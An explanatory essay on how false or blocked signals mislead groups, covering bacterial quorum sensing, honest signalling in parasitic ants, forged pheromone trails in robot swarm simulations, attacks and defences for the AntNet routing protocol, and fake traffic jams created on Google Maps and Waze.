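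A simplified model shows where a rival can intervene. Suppose there are $N$ cells in each millilitre, each releasing $p$ units of the chemical per hour, and that a fraction $d$ of the chemical disappears per hour. The concentration settles at

$$S = \frac{pN}{d}.$$

If the cells respond at a threshold concentration $S^*$, they do so once their density reaches $N = dS^*/p$. A rival that destroys the chemical increases $d$. If the chemical disappears five times as fast, the group must be five times as dense before it acts. A rival that adds $f$ units per millilitre per hour lowers the required density to $(dS^*-f)/p$, so a sparse group acts as a dense one would. The model omits positive feedback, which in many species makes cells release more of the chemical once they detect it.

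In 2000, Yi-Hu Dong, Lian-Hui Zhang and colleagues took a gene from a soil *Bacillus* for an enzyme that breaks down the chemical, and put it into *Erwinia carotovora*, a bacterium that rots vegetables. The altered *Erwinia* released less of the chemical, made less of the enzymes that dissolve plant tissue, and did less damage to potatoes and other plants. The following year, the team reported that tobacco and potato plants carrying the gene resisted the disease better. These experiments show that breaking down the signal is enough to weaken an attack, but they don't show that *Bacillus* evolved the enzyme for this purpose.

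Imitations of a signal can trigger or block the response to it. *Chromobacterium violaceum* makes a purple pigment when its own signal builds up. In 1997, McClean and colleagues found that a mutant unable to make the signal turned purple when they supplied the signal or certain closely related molecules. Related molecules with longer chains kept the cells from turning purple even when the correct signal was present. Other bacteria produce molecules of this longer type, so a neighbour could block the response without destroying the signal.

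Both kinds of interference are shared-medium attacks, because the bacteria respond to the concentration of signal molecules around them regardless of who produced or removed those molecules. A rival can therefore interfere without touching the bacteria.

### When signals stay honest

Biologists call a signal honest when it gives the receiver reliable information, whether or not the sender intends anything. Since deception often benefits the sender, they have tried to explain why honest signals persist.

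Common interest is the simplest explanation for honest signals. A foraging ant gains nothing by leading its nestmates to an empty patch, because its own reproductive success depends on the colony's. Signals between such partners can take little effort to produce and need little checking. This also helps explain why parasites do so well once inside a colony, where members respond to easily produced signals without much checking.

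Where interests conflict, honesty can survive if lying costs more than it gains. Suppose an animal gains $b$ by convincing an opponent that it is strong, and that sending the signal costs a strong animal $c_s$ and a weak one $c_w$. Only strong animals profit from signalling when

$$c_s < b < c_w.$$

The signal can stay honest even if its cost to an honest sender, $c_s$, is zero, as long as bluffing would cost a weak animal more than $b$, perhaps because opponents sometimes attack and expose the bluff. Ants impose a similar cost when they attack intruders with the wrong scent, but they mainly catch poor forgeries, such as the isolated silverfish's, and an intruder that copies the scent well enough escapes attack.

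Some signals are honest because an animal cannot easily fake them. A small frog, for example, has trouble producing the deep call of a large one. A colony's scent is easier to fake because an insect can acquire it without being born there.

### The guest ant's venom display

Boot, Sozanski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guest-ant social parasites avoid conflict with social hosts using venom signaling* that even a parasite can send honest signals. The guest ant *Megalomyrmex symmetochus* lives in the nests of a stingless fungus-farming ant in Panama and eats the hosts' fungus and young. When it meets hosts, it often raises its abdomen and releases venom into the air. Sometimes it also flexes the raised abdomen rhythmically, which biologists call flagging.

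In 51 videos of staged encounters, each between one parasite and five hosts from a colony without parasites, the parasites displayed venom 92 times and stung 25 times. The hosts started most of the fighting, and whenever an encounter included both a bite and a sting, the bite came first. After the first bite, the odds of a more escalated venom behaviour rose about 32-fold, with a wide margin of error (roughly 6- to 189-fold).

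Hosts also backed away, turned aside or tucked in their antennae more often in encounters where the parasite raised its abdomen. Boot and colleagues interpret the display as an honest threat that the parasite may sting, which lets both sides avoid a dangerous fight.

Guest ants and their hosts share some interests. Guest ants cannot live without their host colony, so killing many of its workers would harm them too. They also use their venom to defend the nest against a raiding ant, *Gnamptogenys hartmani*, that would otherwise devastate the fungus garden. Hosts may therefore do better by tolerating the parasites than by fighting them, although they still lose food and young to them.

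The parasites also have good reason to save their venom. Boot and colleagues estimated that one parasite carries enough for about nine stings, and that a host has to be stung about three times for a 90% chance of killing it. A parasite could kill only about three hosts before running out, and hosts outnumber parasites by at least two to one. The venom takes hours to kill, so a stung host can keep fighting.

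This gives the parasite a reason to threaten before it stings, but it does not by itself make the threat honest. In related species, flagging can use much less venom than a sting, so an ant with too little left to win a fight could probably still display. The main risk of bluffing would probably be that hosts ignore the display and attack. Boot and colleagues did not test whether ants with more venom display differently, which would be the most direct test of honesty.

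The evidence that the display changes the hosts' behaviour is also incomplete. The researchers usually could not see the venom and inferred its release from the ants' posture. They did not release venom without an ant present, so they could not separate the chemical's effect from that of the raised abdomen or the rest of the encounter. Flagging, the more vigorous display, was not significantly associated with submission, perhaps because parasites mostly used it after hosts had committed to a fight. Parasites also ended encounters more often than hosts did, so the venom may sometimes just give the parasites time to leave.

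If the display is honest, it also works through a shared medium, because airborne venom can briefly warn several hosts at once. It would be honest only about the danger of a fight. Lorenzi lists the guest ant among the chemically insignificant parasites, whose weak scent helps them escape detection, whereas Boot and colleagues contrast its open use of venom with the stealth of other parasites. The two accounts are compatible if the weak scent prevents many confrontations and the venom display helps settle the rest.

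## What happens when robots follow false pheromone trails?

Engineers have copied ant foraging in robot swarms, usually with a virtual pheromone such as light on a floor, colours on a screen or entries in a map that the robots share. A parasite has to evolve the chemistry that deceives a colony, but a robot that an attacker captures and reprograms can already write marks that the rest of the swarm will follow.

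### A ring of false trails around the nest

Aswale, López and colleagues (2022), in *Hacking the Colony*, simulated a colony of 1,024 ants with a nest in the middle of a field and one food source near the edge. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. The ants used two pheromones. Searchers laid home pheromone, which later led them back to the nest, and ants carrying food laid food pheromone, which led others to the source. A fresh mark had a strength of

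$$1000\,e^{-\lambda\tau},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant and $\tau$ is the time since the ant left the nest (for home pheromone) or the food (for food pheromone). Marks were therefore strongest near the place they led to, so an ant could reach it by walking towards stronger marks. Each mark then lost one unit of strength per simulated second. When an ant marked a spot that already had a mark of the same kind, the spot kept the stronger of the two values. Marks did not add up as they do on the two-branch bridge.

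Every seven steps, an ant sampled 32 random points up to 40 units away and headed for the one with the most pheromone, with a small random error. This response is steeper than the choice rule fitted to real ants, because the ant always chose the strongest point in its sample, even when the difference was slight.

The detractors had the same abilities as the honest ants ("cooperators"), and no ant could tell the two groups or their marks apart. The detractors started in the nest, facing the food. They waited 100 steps and then laid food pheromone continuously, although they had found no food. The attack worked for about 10,000 steps, but the detractors' marks weakened as $\tau$ grew, and the cooperators eventually escaped. Aswale and colleagues then changed the attack to reset each detractor's $\tau$ to zero whenever it passed through the nest.

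This change made the attack persist. The detractors also followed food pheromone, so they were drawn to one another's false trails, and those that returned to the nest set out again laying marks at full strength. The false marks soon surrounded the nest. Cooperators leaving the nest detected strong food pheromone on every side and circled within it.

The attack works because a stronger mark normally indicates that food is closer. A genuine food trail is weakest at the nest, the end farthest from the food, but the detractors' marks were strongest there. Each spot also kept only its strongest mark, so hundreds of cooperators could not outweigh a few detractors by marking a genuine trail more often.

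In a colony without detractors, each cooperator collected 21.74 units of food on average. At the published walking speed, an ant had time for at most about 27 round trips, so the colony was working fairly close to its limit. With 32 detractors, 3.13% of the colony, the average fell to 0.14. Only 13.10% of cooperators brought back any food, and they did so in the first fifth of the run. Most of them got stuck in the ring when they returned to the nest and never reached the food again. Ants already carrying food got home without trouble because they followed home pheromone, which the detractors left alone.

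Aswale and colleagues also varied how fast the false marks evaporated. When these marks never evaporated, four detractors were enough to cut the food per cooperator to about 5% of normal. When they evaporated more than about five times as fast as honest marks, detractors had to make up a much larger share of the colony for the attack to work.

The detractors had the advantage of knowing from the start which direction the food was in, and of starting before there was any honest trail to compete with. They began laying marks at step 100, and an ant needs more than 900 steps to walk from the nest to the food. The results therefore show that a few detractors can keep a colony from establishing its trails, but not that so few could break up a trail the colony already used heavily.

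### A pheromone that warns

The cooperators' defence was a third pheromone, which Aswale and colleagues call cautionary pheromone. Each cooperator had a limited amount of patience, which ran down while it followed food pheromone without finding food. It laid cautionary pheromone as it searched, with a strength of

$$1000\,e^{-\lambda\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the patience it had left. A fresh searcher's warnings were faint, and those of an ant that had run out of patience were at full strength. Patience recovered when the ant found food or when there was no food pheromone nearby to warn about.

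An ant choosing its direction ignored any spot where the cautionary pheromone was stronger than the food pheromone. If this ruled out every spot around it, the ant walked straight ahead with some random error. Ants circling in the false ring gradually covered it with cautionary pheromone until they stopped following the ring and walked out. Some then found the real food and laid a genuine trail.

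The table compares three attacks with and without this defence, using the best settings that the researchers report for the defence in each case.

| Detractors in the colony | Evaporation of false marks | Food per cooperator, no defence | Food per cooperator, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.13% | Same as honest marks | 0.14 | Over 8 |
| 12.5% | Five times as fast | 0.12 | Almost 8 |
| 50% | None | 0.02 | 0.35 |

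In the first case, more than 96% of cooperators now found food at least once, but eight units is less than 40% of what the colony collected without an attack. The defence also depended on its settings. Cooperators collected only one to five units if patience was very short or very long, or recovered too slowly. Aswale and colleagues explain that these ants became too cautious and doubted genuine trails as well. They do not report how much the warnings would hinder a colony that has no detractors, which a designer would need to know before adopting them.

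The defence failed completely against the largest attack. The cooperators formed a circle around the nest, where their warnings faded before they could outweigh the attackers' permanent marks. The test favoured the attackers, who made up half the colony and were the only robots with a permanent pheromone. Still, the result suggests that a warning has to last about as long as the false trail it counters.

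### If detractors forged the warnings

Nothing in Aswale and colleagues' model prevents a detractor from laying the new pheromone, although they write that it "must be difficult for detractors to exploit". The detractors in their experiments forged only food pheromone.

Under the model's rules, a warning can be as strong as the strongest possible food mark, while a genuine food trail weakens with distance from the food. A detractor that laid forged warnings at full strength along a genuine trail would therefore make searching ants ignore nearly all of the trail's food marks, even though the marks would still be there.

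Covering genuine trails with false warnings might do less harm than surrounding the nest with a ring of false food marks. An ant that ignores a trail wanders and may find the food by chance, whereas an ant in the ring can hardly leave the nest. An attacker who does both would probably do more harm than either attack alone. Honest warnings would still help cooperators out of the ring, but the cooperators would then find no trail they were willing to follow. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

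Slave-making ants scatter their victims with imitation alarm scents, which gives some reason to worry that false warnings could also disrupt robots. A designer could try to restrict who can lay warnings, but the robots would then need a way to recognise one another, and cautionary pheromone is appealing because it works without that.

### Waypoints that lead to capture

The detractors in the ant simulation waste their victims' time. *Robust Mitigation Strategy for Misleading Pheromone Trails in Foraging Robot Swarms* (Luna and Lu, 2025) studies detractors that remove other robots from the swarm. Luna and Lu used ARGoS, a robot swarm simulator, and placed 24 honest foragers in a square arena with eight clusters of resources and a collection point in the centre.

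These robots mark resources with virtual waypoints, which are coordinates that other robots can visit, rather than with continuous trails. A robot that finds resources counts the other resources nearby, carries one back to the centre, and may then post a waypoint. The more resources it counted, the more likely it is to post one. A waypoint's strength starts at 1 and decays exponentially, and the system deletes the waypoint once its strength falls below a threshold.

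Detractors behave like ordinary foragers, except that they post coordinates close to hidden capture sites. A forager that reaches one is permanently removed from the task. Luna and Lu compare this to the buffalo jump, a hunting method in which people drove herds over cliffs.

Without detractors, the swarm collected about 85% of the resources. Adding detractors equal to 10% of the number of foragers, which is two or three robots, reduced collection to 57.92%. Adding detractors equal to 50% reduced it to 43.66%. The smaller group therefore caused about two-thirds as much loss as a group five times its size.

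In a separate experiment with 25% detractors and no defence, Luna and Lu varied how readily all the robots posted waypoints. At the two settings with the most frequent posting, the detractors captured around 90% of the foragers. At the setting with the least frequent posting, they captured 14.31%, and the swarm collected 73.19% of the resources, compared with about 62% at those two settings. The researchers changed the posting rate for honest robots and detractors together, so the improvement may have come mainly from the detractors posting less.

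### Strikes for late returns

The defence estimates the travel time to each waypoint from its distance and the robots' average speed. If a robot follows a waypoint and does not return in time, the robot that posted the waypoint gets a strike. A robot with five strikes is excluded from the swarm.

The system would lose many foragers if it waited for five failures from each detractor, so Luna and Lu judge robots in groups. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN first groups waypoints that lie close together. The system then links any two clusters that contain waypoints from the same robot. Suppose robots 2 and 4 have posted waypoints near one capture site, and robots 4 and 5 near another. Robot 4 connects the two clusters, so when a forager disappears at either site, all three robots get a strike.

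Honest robots are sometimes late because of obstacles or collisions. When a robot returns late, the system raises its estimate for that trip and removes a strike from everyone in the group, or readmits them if it has already excluded them.

The defence improved collection by 16.06% with 10% detractors and by 12.33% with 50%. Luna and Lu do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but either way the swarm stayed well below the 85% it collected without detractors. The defence also reduced captures by up to 65.69%. It still worked with as many as sixteen obstacles in the arena, an important test because the method treats lateness as a sign of deceit and obstacles could delay honest robots too.

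The system must lose a forager for each lasting strike it records, which probably explains part of the remaining gap. It started with only 24 foragers. With 50% detractors, captures peaked at 2.6 per minute in the fourth minute and had almost stopped by the sixteenth. Luna and Lu attribute the decline to the removal of detractors, but it may also have occurred partly because fewer foragers were left to capture. With only 10% detractors, the system was slow to exclude them, and its rate of exclusions did not peak until the eleventh minute.

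The method would probably also miss a detractor that only wasted robots' time, as the detractors in the ant simulation did, because it detects places that robots do not return from. If a detractor posts coordinates of empty ground, every robot it deceives comes back, some of them late, and under the rule for late returns each late arrival removes a strike.

The grouping step depends on knowing which robot posted each waypoint. A detractor that could take a new identity would start again with no strikes and no links to its partners. One that could post under an honest robot's name would get that robot punished. Even if identities were secure, a detractor could report a few genuine resource sites along with its false ones. Its waypoints would then fall into the same clusters as those of honest robots, and the honest robots would share its strikes. Luna and Lu gave each robot a fixed, truthful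 identity and had detractors report only capture sites, so their results don't show how the method would perform against these attacks.

### Resisting a false claim without finding its source

Some defences do not involve identifying attackers. In *Swarm attack*, Primiero, Tuci and colleagues (2018) gave each agent a rule that set how easily it changed its opinion.

The simulation had 100 agents moving at random on a 30 by 30 grid. Ten discoverers held a true claim, between five and ten attackers held a false one, and neither group ever changed its claim. The remaining agents, the receivers, started with no opinion and had no way to check either claim. A receiver that shared a cell with an informed agent heard that agent's claim. The receiver accepted the first claim it heard, and afterwards switched to a conflicting claim with probability $p$.

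Primiero and colleagues first kept $p$ fixed at 1, 0.5 or 0.001. The receivers never reached agreement in 360 runs of 50,000 steps each, or in much longer runs. With five attackers, 20 or more receivers typically held the false claim at the end.

In the adaptive version, $p$ starts at 1 for every receiver and changes with what it hears:

$$p \to k\,p \ \text{ after agreement}, \qquad p \to p/z \ \text{ after contradiction}.$$

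With $k=0.8$, each agreement makes the receiver a little more stubborn. One contradiction undoes one agreement if $z$ is also 0.8, and about four if $z$ is 0.4. The table gives the results for $k=0.8$, combining the runs with $z$ at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Attackers (against ten discoverers) | Runs in which all receivers came to hold the true claim |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59 of 60 |
| 6 | 59 of 60 |
| 7 | 60 of 60 |
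| 8 | 49 of 60 |
| 9 | 43 of 60 |
| 10 | 30 of 60 |

With $z=1$, contradiction had no effect on $p$, so receivers became resistant to change and stayed that way. Only five of those 120 runs ended with the agents agreeing on the truth. Agents needed to be able to recover from an early mistake.

The defence works by positive feedback. Receivers hear the true claim slightly more often because more robots are committed to it. This makes those who hold it less likely to switch, and the small lead grows until everyone agrees. The process would work the same way for a false claim. With ten attackers against ten discoverers, the swarm was about equally likely to settle on either claim, and if the attackers outnumbered the discoverers, it would presumably settle on the false one.

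The agents also pass claims directly to one another when they meet, which limits what the result implies for trails. An attacker that meets others one at a time can spread its claim only about as often as any other agent. If it could leave many marks in a shared medium, readers would encounter its claim more often than the number of attackers warrants, and the same rule would favour whoever wrote the most.

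A false claim can survive even when no one is trying to spread it. In the simulation described in *Studying the impact of obstructed communication using a novel multi-agent foraging simulation* (Ruigrok, 2025), agents tell one another where they have found food, but sometimes mishear the location. They prefer food closer to the central drop-off point, so an error that places a food source closer to it spreads. Later errors move the reported location closer still, until the agents crowd around the centre and collect almost nothing. Ruigrok calls this a phantom swarm.

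When an agent in a phantom swarm reaches the reported location and finds no food, it deletes the location from its memory and leaves to search elsewhere. On the way out, it meets agents still heading in, who tell it about the same location, and it turns back towards it. The false location persists because agents spread it faster than they disprove it. Phantom swarms were therefore more common in larger groups and when agents communicated more often or, up to a point, over longer distances.

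Ruigrok tried two remedies. In the first, agents ignored a report of food within their own sensing range if they sensed none there. This made phantom swarms rarer and shorter, but large errors could still sustain them when the reported food was too far away for the listener to check. A deliberate liar could choose such a location every time. In the second remedy, agents ignored any report that agents had already passed on more than twice. Together, the two remedies almost eliminated phantom swarms, even in the most difficult conditions Ruigrok tested.

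The limit on repetition works because each report carries an accurate count of how often agents have passed it on. An attacker could reset the count and claim to have seen the food first-hand. As with the strikes for late returns, the defence would then depend on whether anyone could verify where a report came from. The limit would also hinder swarms that use messengers to carry news over long distances.

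### Blocking true marks

An attacker can also mislead robots without writing anything false. *Stealthy Attacks on Pheromone Swarming* (Kelly, Richter and Guirguis, 2013) examines attacks that selectively block the updates robots use to share digital pheromones.

Their robots patrol a grid. Each puts a repulsive mark on the cell it has just left, so that others go elsewhere, while permanent attractive marks draw the robots to places that need frequent visits. The marks exist only as numbers in each robot's copy of a map, which the robots update by sending messages through a server. If jamming blocks an update, the mark is missing from the other robots' maps, whereas a robot blocked from reading a physical trail might still read it later. Robots with missing marks may then drive into a cell that another robot is using, or search one that it has just searched.

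Kelly and colleagues assumed an attacker that knows every robot's position and map and can block any message. In the simplest attack, it blocks every message. In the proximity attack, it blocks a robot's updates only when another robot is nearby, because that is when an outdated map is most likely to cause a collision. In the threshold attack, it blocks an update only if the loss would make the robots' maps differ from the true map by more than a set amount.

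In simulations with three robots on a 10 by 10 grid, the proximity attack blocked about 10% to 50% as many messages as the complete attack, depending on its radius, but caused 45% to 99% as many collisions. For each message blocked, it caused up to 13.5 times as many collisions, and the threshold attack caused up to 14.7 times as many. In a larger simulation with ten robots, both selective attacks did more damage than blocking a similar number of messages at random, so the damage depends on which messages are blocked as well as how many.

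The attacks also made robots visit attractive places more often than they should have. The robots still had the permanent attractive marks in their maps but had lost many of the repulsive marks that would have sent them elsewhere. An operator who measured only how often the robots visited important places might conclude that the swarm was doing well.

Blocking barely worked when the attacker cut off only the robots near the sender, because more distant robots still received the update and passed it on, which repaired the gap within a step. Repeating information thus protects a swarm against lost marks, although in Ruigrok's simulation it also makes false marks persist.

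Kelly and colleagues did not test any defences, but their results suggest monitoring both map distortion and collisions. The threshold attack can distort the robots' maps considerably while causing few collisions, whereas the proximity attack causes many collisions but less distortion. A system that monitors only one of these effects could miss an attacker who knows which one.

### Tests on physical robots

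Kelly and colleagues repeated their experiment with real robots, small wheeled iRobot Creates that carried netbook computers around a 4 by 6 grid. They ran each scenario eight times, with up to 100 steps per run. With no attack, the robots never collided. The table gives the averages for each attack on a grid without attractive marks.

| Attack | Steps before the first collision | Messages blocked by then |
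|---|---|---|
| Complete | 23 | 46 |
| Proximity | 14 | 3 |
| Threshold | 22 | 14 |

Blocking just three messages caused a collision, and did so sooner than a total blackout. Adding one attractive location to the grid cut the damage per blocked message by 78% for the proximity attack and raised it by 81% for the threshold attack, though both still did more damage per blocked message than the complete attack. Eight runs are too few to rely on the exact figures. The researchers used real robots but simulated radio jamming by dropping messages at the server. A real attacker would also have to find out where the robots were and what their maps contained.

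Physical tests with false information are harder to find. Robohub's *Robust distributed decision making in robot swarms* describes experiments with Kilobots, the same small robots used to show how crowding defeats repellent marks. Some of the Kilobots mimicked a malfunction by adopting beliefs at random and signalling them to their neighbours. Robots using a decision rule that let them pass through an undecided state coped better with the faulty ones than robots using a more standard voting rule, but took longer to decide. However, the robots signalled to one another directly rather than leaving traces, and random beliefs are a milder threat than a coordinated lie.

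The evidence on forged robot trails, and on defences against them, still comes from simulation, although equipment for physical tests seems to be available. *ColCOSΦ* (2019) describes a system in which small robots drive over a colour screen that displays several virtual pheromones at once, including an alarm pheromone, which would suit a test of forged warnings. *GenGrid* (2025) presents an inexpensive, open-source floor of illuminated cells that can represent trails or obstacles, though its developers built only two robots to try it out.

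Simulations could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about real robots. Erratic movement, which may have helped the real Kilobots in a crowd, might also help robots escape a ring of false trails. But wheels slip and batteries run down, so honest robots would return late more often, and a defence that treats lateness as evidence of an attack would wrongly flag more of them.

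## What happens when networks and navigation services follow false traces?

Computer networks, like robots that share a digital map, coordinate through entries in a table rather than marks on the ground. A router, the device that passes data from one link to the next, looks up each packet's destination in a routing table to decide where to forward it. Anyone who can falsify the table can redirect packets without touching the packets themselves. Navigation apps similarly route drivers using a shared traffic map, which is built from the locations and speeds that other drivers' phones report.

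### How AntNet finds a route

*AntNet* (Di Caro and Dorigo, 1998) modelled a routing method on foraging ants. Each router, or node, keeps a table that gives every neighbouring node a probability for each destination. Small packets called ants update the probabilities.

Nodes regularly send out forward ants, each towards a particular destination. At every node on the way, the ant chooses the next one at random, favouring neighbours with high probabilities and short queues. It records its route and the time taken. At the destination it hands this record to a backward ant, which retraces the route to the source. At each node, the backward ant raises the probability of the neighbour it has just come from, $f$, and lowers the others:

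$$P_f \leftarrow P_f + r(1-P_f), \qquad P_n \leftarrow P_n - rP_n \ \text{ for } n \neq f.$$

The reward $r$ lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the trip was fast compared with that node's recent trip times. Data packets and later ants then follow the updated probabilities, which creates the same positive feedback as a scent trail.

*When Ants Attack* (Zhong and Evans, 2002) is an early security study of AntNet. It simulates a network of five nodes, with all traffic going from node 0 to node 4. The good path has two links and runs through node 1, while the rival path has three and runs through nodes 2 and 3. Each link takes 1.6 milliseconds (ms), so the good path takes 3.2 ms and the rival 4.8 ms. Once a link's probability reaches 0.7, all the data uses it.

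Without an attacker, the network soon settled on the good path. When node 1 failed after 200 seconds, traffic moved to the rival path, and it moved back when the node recovered 300 seconds later. The ants on the two-branch bridge could not have switched back so easily, because their trails record only how many ants have passed. AntNet's ants also carry travel times, so a few of them can reveal that a neglected path is faster.

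### Forged ants

In the first attack, Zhong and Evans had an intruder take over node 2. For every genuine backward ant that reached it, node 2 sent ten forged ones to node 0. Nearly all the data then switched to the slower path.

The forged ants reported a travel time of 4.8 ms, which was correct. The attack relied on repetition, as a simplified calculation shows. Let $p$ be the probability of the link to node 2, and suppose that each ant earns a small fixed reward, $r_1$ on the good path or $r_2$ on the slower one. An ant returns through node 1 with probability $1-p$ and lowers $p$ by $r_1p$, or returns through node 2 with probability $p$ and raises $p$ by $r_2(1-p)$. The average change per ant is

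$$p(1-p)(r_2-r_1).$$

This change is negative because $r_1$ is larger than $r_2$, so the good path wins. If ten forged ants follow each genuine one from node 2, the change becomes roughly $p(1-p)(11r_2-r_1)$, and the good path wins only if its reward is more than eleven times the bad path's.

The remedy gives each ant an identifier made up of its source and a counter number. Every node lists the forward ants that pass through it. It accepts a backward ant only if the identifier is on the list, and then deletes the entry, so a copy of the same ant has no effect. Entries also expire if no ant returns in time. In the simulation, this defence defeated the attack.

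### Dropped ants

For the second attack, Zhong and Evans added a node 5 beyond node 4 and made it the destination, so that both paths passed through node 4. The intruder now controlled node 4 and discarded every forward ant that came through node 1. Because no ants returned along the good path through node 1, node 0 abandoned it. The data took the longer route, with a travel time of 6.4 ms, leaving node 4 with exclusive use of the link between it and node 1.

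Identifiers do not help here, because the intruder forges nothing. The loss is also hard to detect, since it often looks just like an ordinary network failure. But the attack depends on the intruder's position. A node off the best path that drops ants only drives traffic away from itself, which helps the network find the best path sooner.

### False travel times

The third attack alters genuine ants. In the version of AntNet that Zhong and Evans tested, ants travel in separate queues from data, so their own travel time does not show how congested a path is. Instead, each node estimates the delay on its next link, and the backward ant adds up these estimates on its way home. If $L(x,y)$ is the delay from node $x$ to the next node $y$, the total at $x$ is

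$$T_x = L(x,y) + T_y.$$

The intruder at node 2 reset the total delay to zero. Node 0 then added its own 1.6 ms, so the competing path appeared to take 1.6 ms instead of 4.8 ms. All the data moved to that path.

An identifier cannot prevent this because the ant is genuine. Node 0 could compare the reported time with the time the ant took to return, but this only limits how far the reported time can be falsified. Ants bypass the data queues, so an ant carrying an accurate total can still return sooner than that total suggests.

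Zhong and Evans therefore proposed digital signatures, which let other nodes check who wrote a record and whether anyone has changed it. As an ant travels to its destination, each node signs its own name, the next node's name and the ant's identifier. The destination signs the complete path. As the ant returns, each node signs its delay estimate, and the source checks all the signatures.

A compromised node can still report a false delay for its own outgoing link, because a signature only verifies who sent the report, not whether it is true. In the five-node network, node 2 could report that its link to node 3 has no delay, which would make the rival path appear to take 3.2 ms, the same as the good path. If the intruder also controlled node 3, the two false reports would bring the apparent time back down to 1.6 ms.

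They also use a lot of a small device's resources. Zhong and Evans suggest a less demanding check. Before switching to a new link, a node sends a test packet over it. The packet waits in the same queues as data, and the destination signs and returns it. This would expose a claim of zero delay, but the nodes need synchronised clocks or must assume that the trip takes the same time in both directions. A compromised node could also forward the test packet promptly and delay the data afterwards. Zhong and Evans simulated the identifiers, but only described the signatures and test packets.

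### The critical region

An intruder's position limits what it can achieve by falsifying travel times. A compromised node $x$ can falsify the time from itself to the destination, but the nodes between it and the source $S$ add their own delays afterwards. If $T(S,x)$ is the shortest travel time from $S$ to $x$ and those nodes are honest, then

$$\text{time reported to } S \;\geq\; T(S,x) + 0,$$

where the zero is the boldest claim that $x$ can make. If $T(S,x)$ is longer than the best path to the destination, the path through $x$ cannot look best. Zhong and Evans call the nodes that $S$ can reach at least as quickly as it can reach the destination the critical region.

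They illustrate this by adding node 5 to the original network and connecting it to node 3 and to node 4, the destination. Every link takes one unit of time, so the good path takes two units.

| Compromised node | Shortest time it can make a path appear to take | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Node 2 | 1 | Its path looks best |
| Node 3 | 2 | Its path ties with the good one and gets half the traffic |
| Node 5 | 3 | None |

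The argument assumes that the nodes inside the region are honest, since any of them could report a false travel time. It also assumes that nodes reject negative times, which are easy to spot, and that the identifiers work. Without identifiers, an intruder could succeed by repeating even an accurate travel time, as the forged ants did.

The region also changes with traffic. A node outside it can flood the best path with data until that path slows down, which enlarges the region and may bring the node inside. The node has to keep flooding the path, because routes soon return to normal once the congestion clears. How well this works depends on the layout of the network. In the example, slowing only the path through node 1 would not be enough for node 5, because it could only tie with the honest path through nodes 2 and 3, which takes three units.

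Zhong and Evans conclude that only nodes inside the region need resource-intensive signatures. This would greatly reduce overhead when traffic runs between one source and one destination, but a real network has many such pairs, each with its own region. A node that is harmless to one pair will often be close to the source of another, so most nodes might still need them.

The experiments used five or six nodes and one stream of data, so they provide little evidence of how far the damage would spread in a large network. The basic weakness also exists outside ant-based routing. Zhong and Evans cite earlier work by Vetter, Wang and Wu, who found that one compromised router could disrupt OSPF, a conventional routing protocol.

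### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

A false report on a traffic map usually works by repelling drivers. A false jam can still reinforce itself, because drivers who avoid the street no longer report that it is clear, even though they don't add to the apparent jam.

The artist Simon Weckert created a false traffic jam on Google Maps in Berlin and published the result in February 2020. He pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through the streets, including past Google's office. Google Maps interpreted the phones as slow vehicles and changed the street from green to red on the map. *Google Maps Hacks* (Ahlert, 2020), a text accompanying the work, discusses how virtual maps can change the way people use real cities.

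In Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), Weckert explains that he got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam although there were hardly any cars nearby. The demonstrators' phones had apparently produced a false trace by accident. He spent more than a year gathering enough phones, which he borrowed from friends or rented for one day. Each had its own Google account and SIM card. Someone else later repeated the trick with as few as 20 phones.

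The effect was fragile. 9to5Google's *Google Maps 'hack' uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports that the cart had to keep moving and often had to go up and down the same street before a jam appeared. When one car using Google Maps drove past at normal speed, the street turned green again. Weckert's evidence is a video and his own account, and neither article reports how many drivers took another route.

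Google responded that it welcomed creative uses of Maps because they help improve it. It said it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Telling vehicle types apart could help against phones in a handcart, but not against phones in a slowly driven car.

### Simulated cars in Waze

A few years before Weckert's demonstration, researchers had shown that an attacker could simulate the phones. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) demonstrated an attack on the navigation app Waze with up to 15 simulated phones. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) increased the number to 1,000, all on a single server. This is a Sybil attack, in which one adversary poses as many independent users.

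Wang and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board and tried to avoid affecting real drivers. They chose remote roads, mostly worked between two and five in the morning, and constantly checked for other Waze users nearby. They ended two tests early because someone approached.

On an empty road, one slow simulated car always created a false jam. The jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove by, but disappeared within two to five minutes once the combined reports showed normal speeds. In the largest test, 1,000 simulated cars drove slowly along a secluded Texas highway for an hour. The jam appeared after five minutes and stayed until the end. Wang and colleagues also confirmed that Waze would reroute a driver when a false jam made the original route look slower. False accident reports appeared on Google Maps, but the false jams did not.

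On a busier road, the simulated cars have to outvote real ones. By mixing slow and fast simulated cars, Wang and colleagues inferred that Waze gave extra weight to the larger group. If $N$ cars pass, of which $M$ are in the larger group, the displayed speed was close to

$$\frac{M\,S_{\text{majority}} + (N-M)\,S_{\text{average}}}{N},$$

where $S_{\text{majority}}$ is the speed of the larger group and $S_{\text{average}}$ is the average over all the cars.

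Suppose three real cars pass at 30 mph and two false ones at 10. The plain average is 22 mph, but the formula gives 26.8, which is closer to the real speed. With three false cars and two real ones, the average is 18 mph and the formula gives 13.2, which is further from it. Favouring the majority therefore protects the map until false cars outnumber real ones, and then makes the attack stronger. Simulated cars cost almost nothing, so an attacker could easily outnumber the real cars on most roads.

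Repeated visits also kept a false jam in place despite evidence that traffic was moving. The jam lasted throughout a 50-minute test in which three slow simulated cars and two fast ones, which represented honest drivers, passed the same spot every ten minutes.

### Checking that phones have really met

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on simulated cars never meeting real ones. When two phones seem close together, Waze would have one broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and the other report what it received. Wi-Fi has a short range, so a correct answer shows that the phones are near each other. In tests between cars travelling at about 65 mph, the second phone received the code 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

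Over time, these meetings link users into a network. An attacker can fake meetings between simulated cars, but can connect them to real drivers only by taking physical phones out on the road. An algorithm called SybilRank starts from a few trusted points, such as known public Wi-Fi hotspots, and follows short random chains of meetings. These chains rarely cross the few links into the false group, so false users get low scores.

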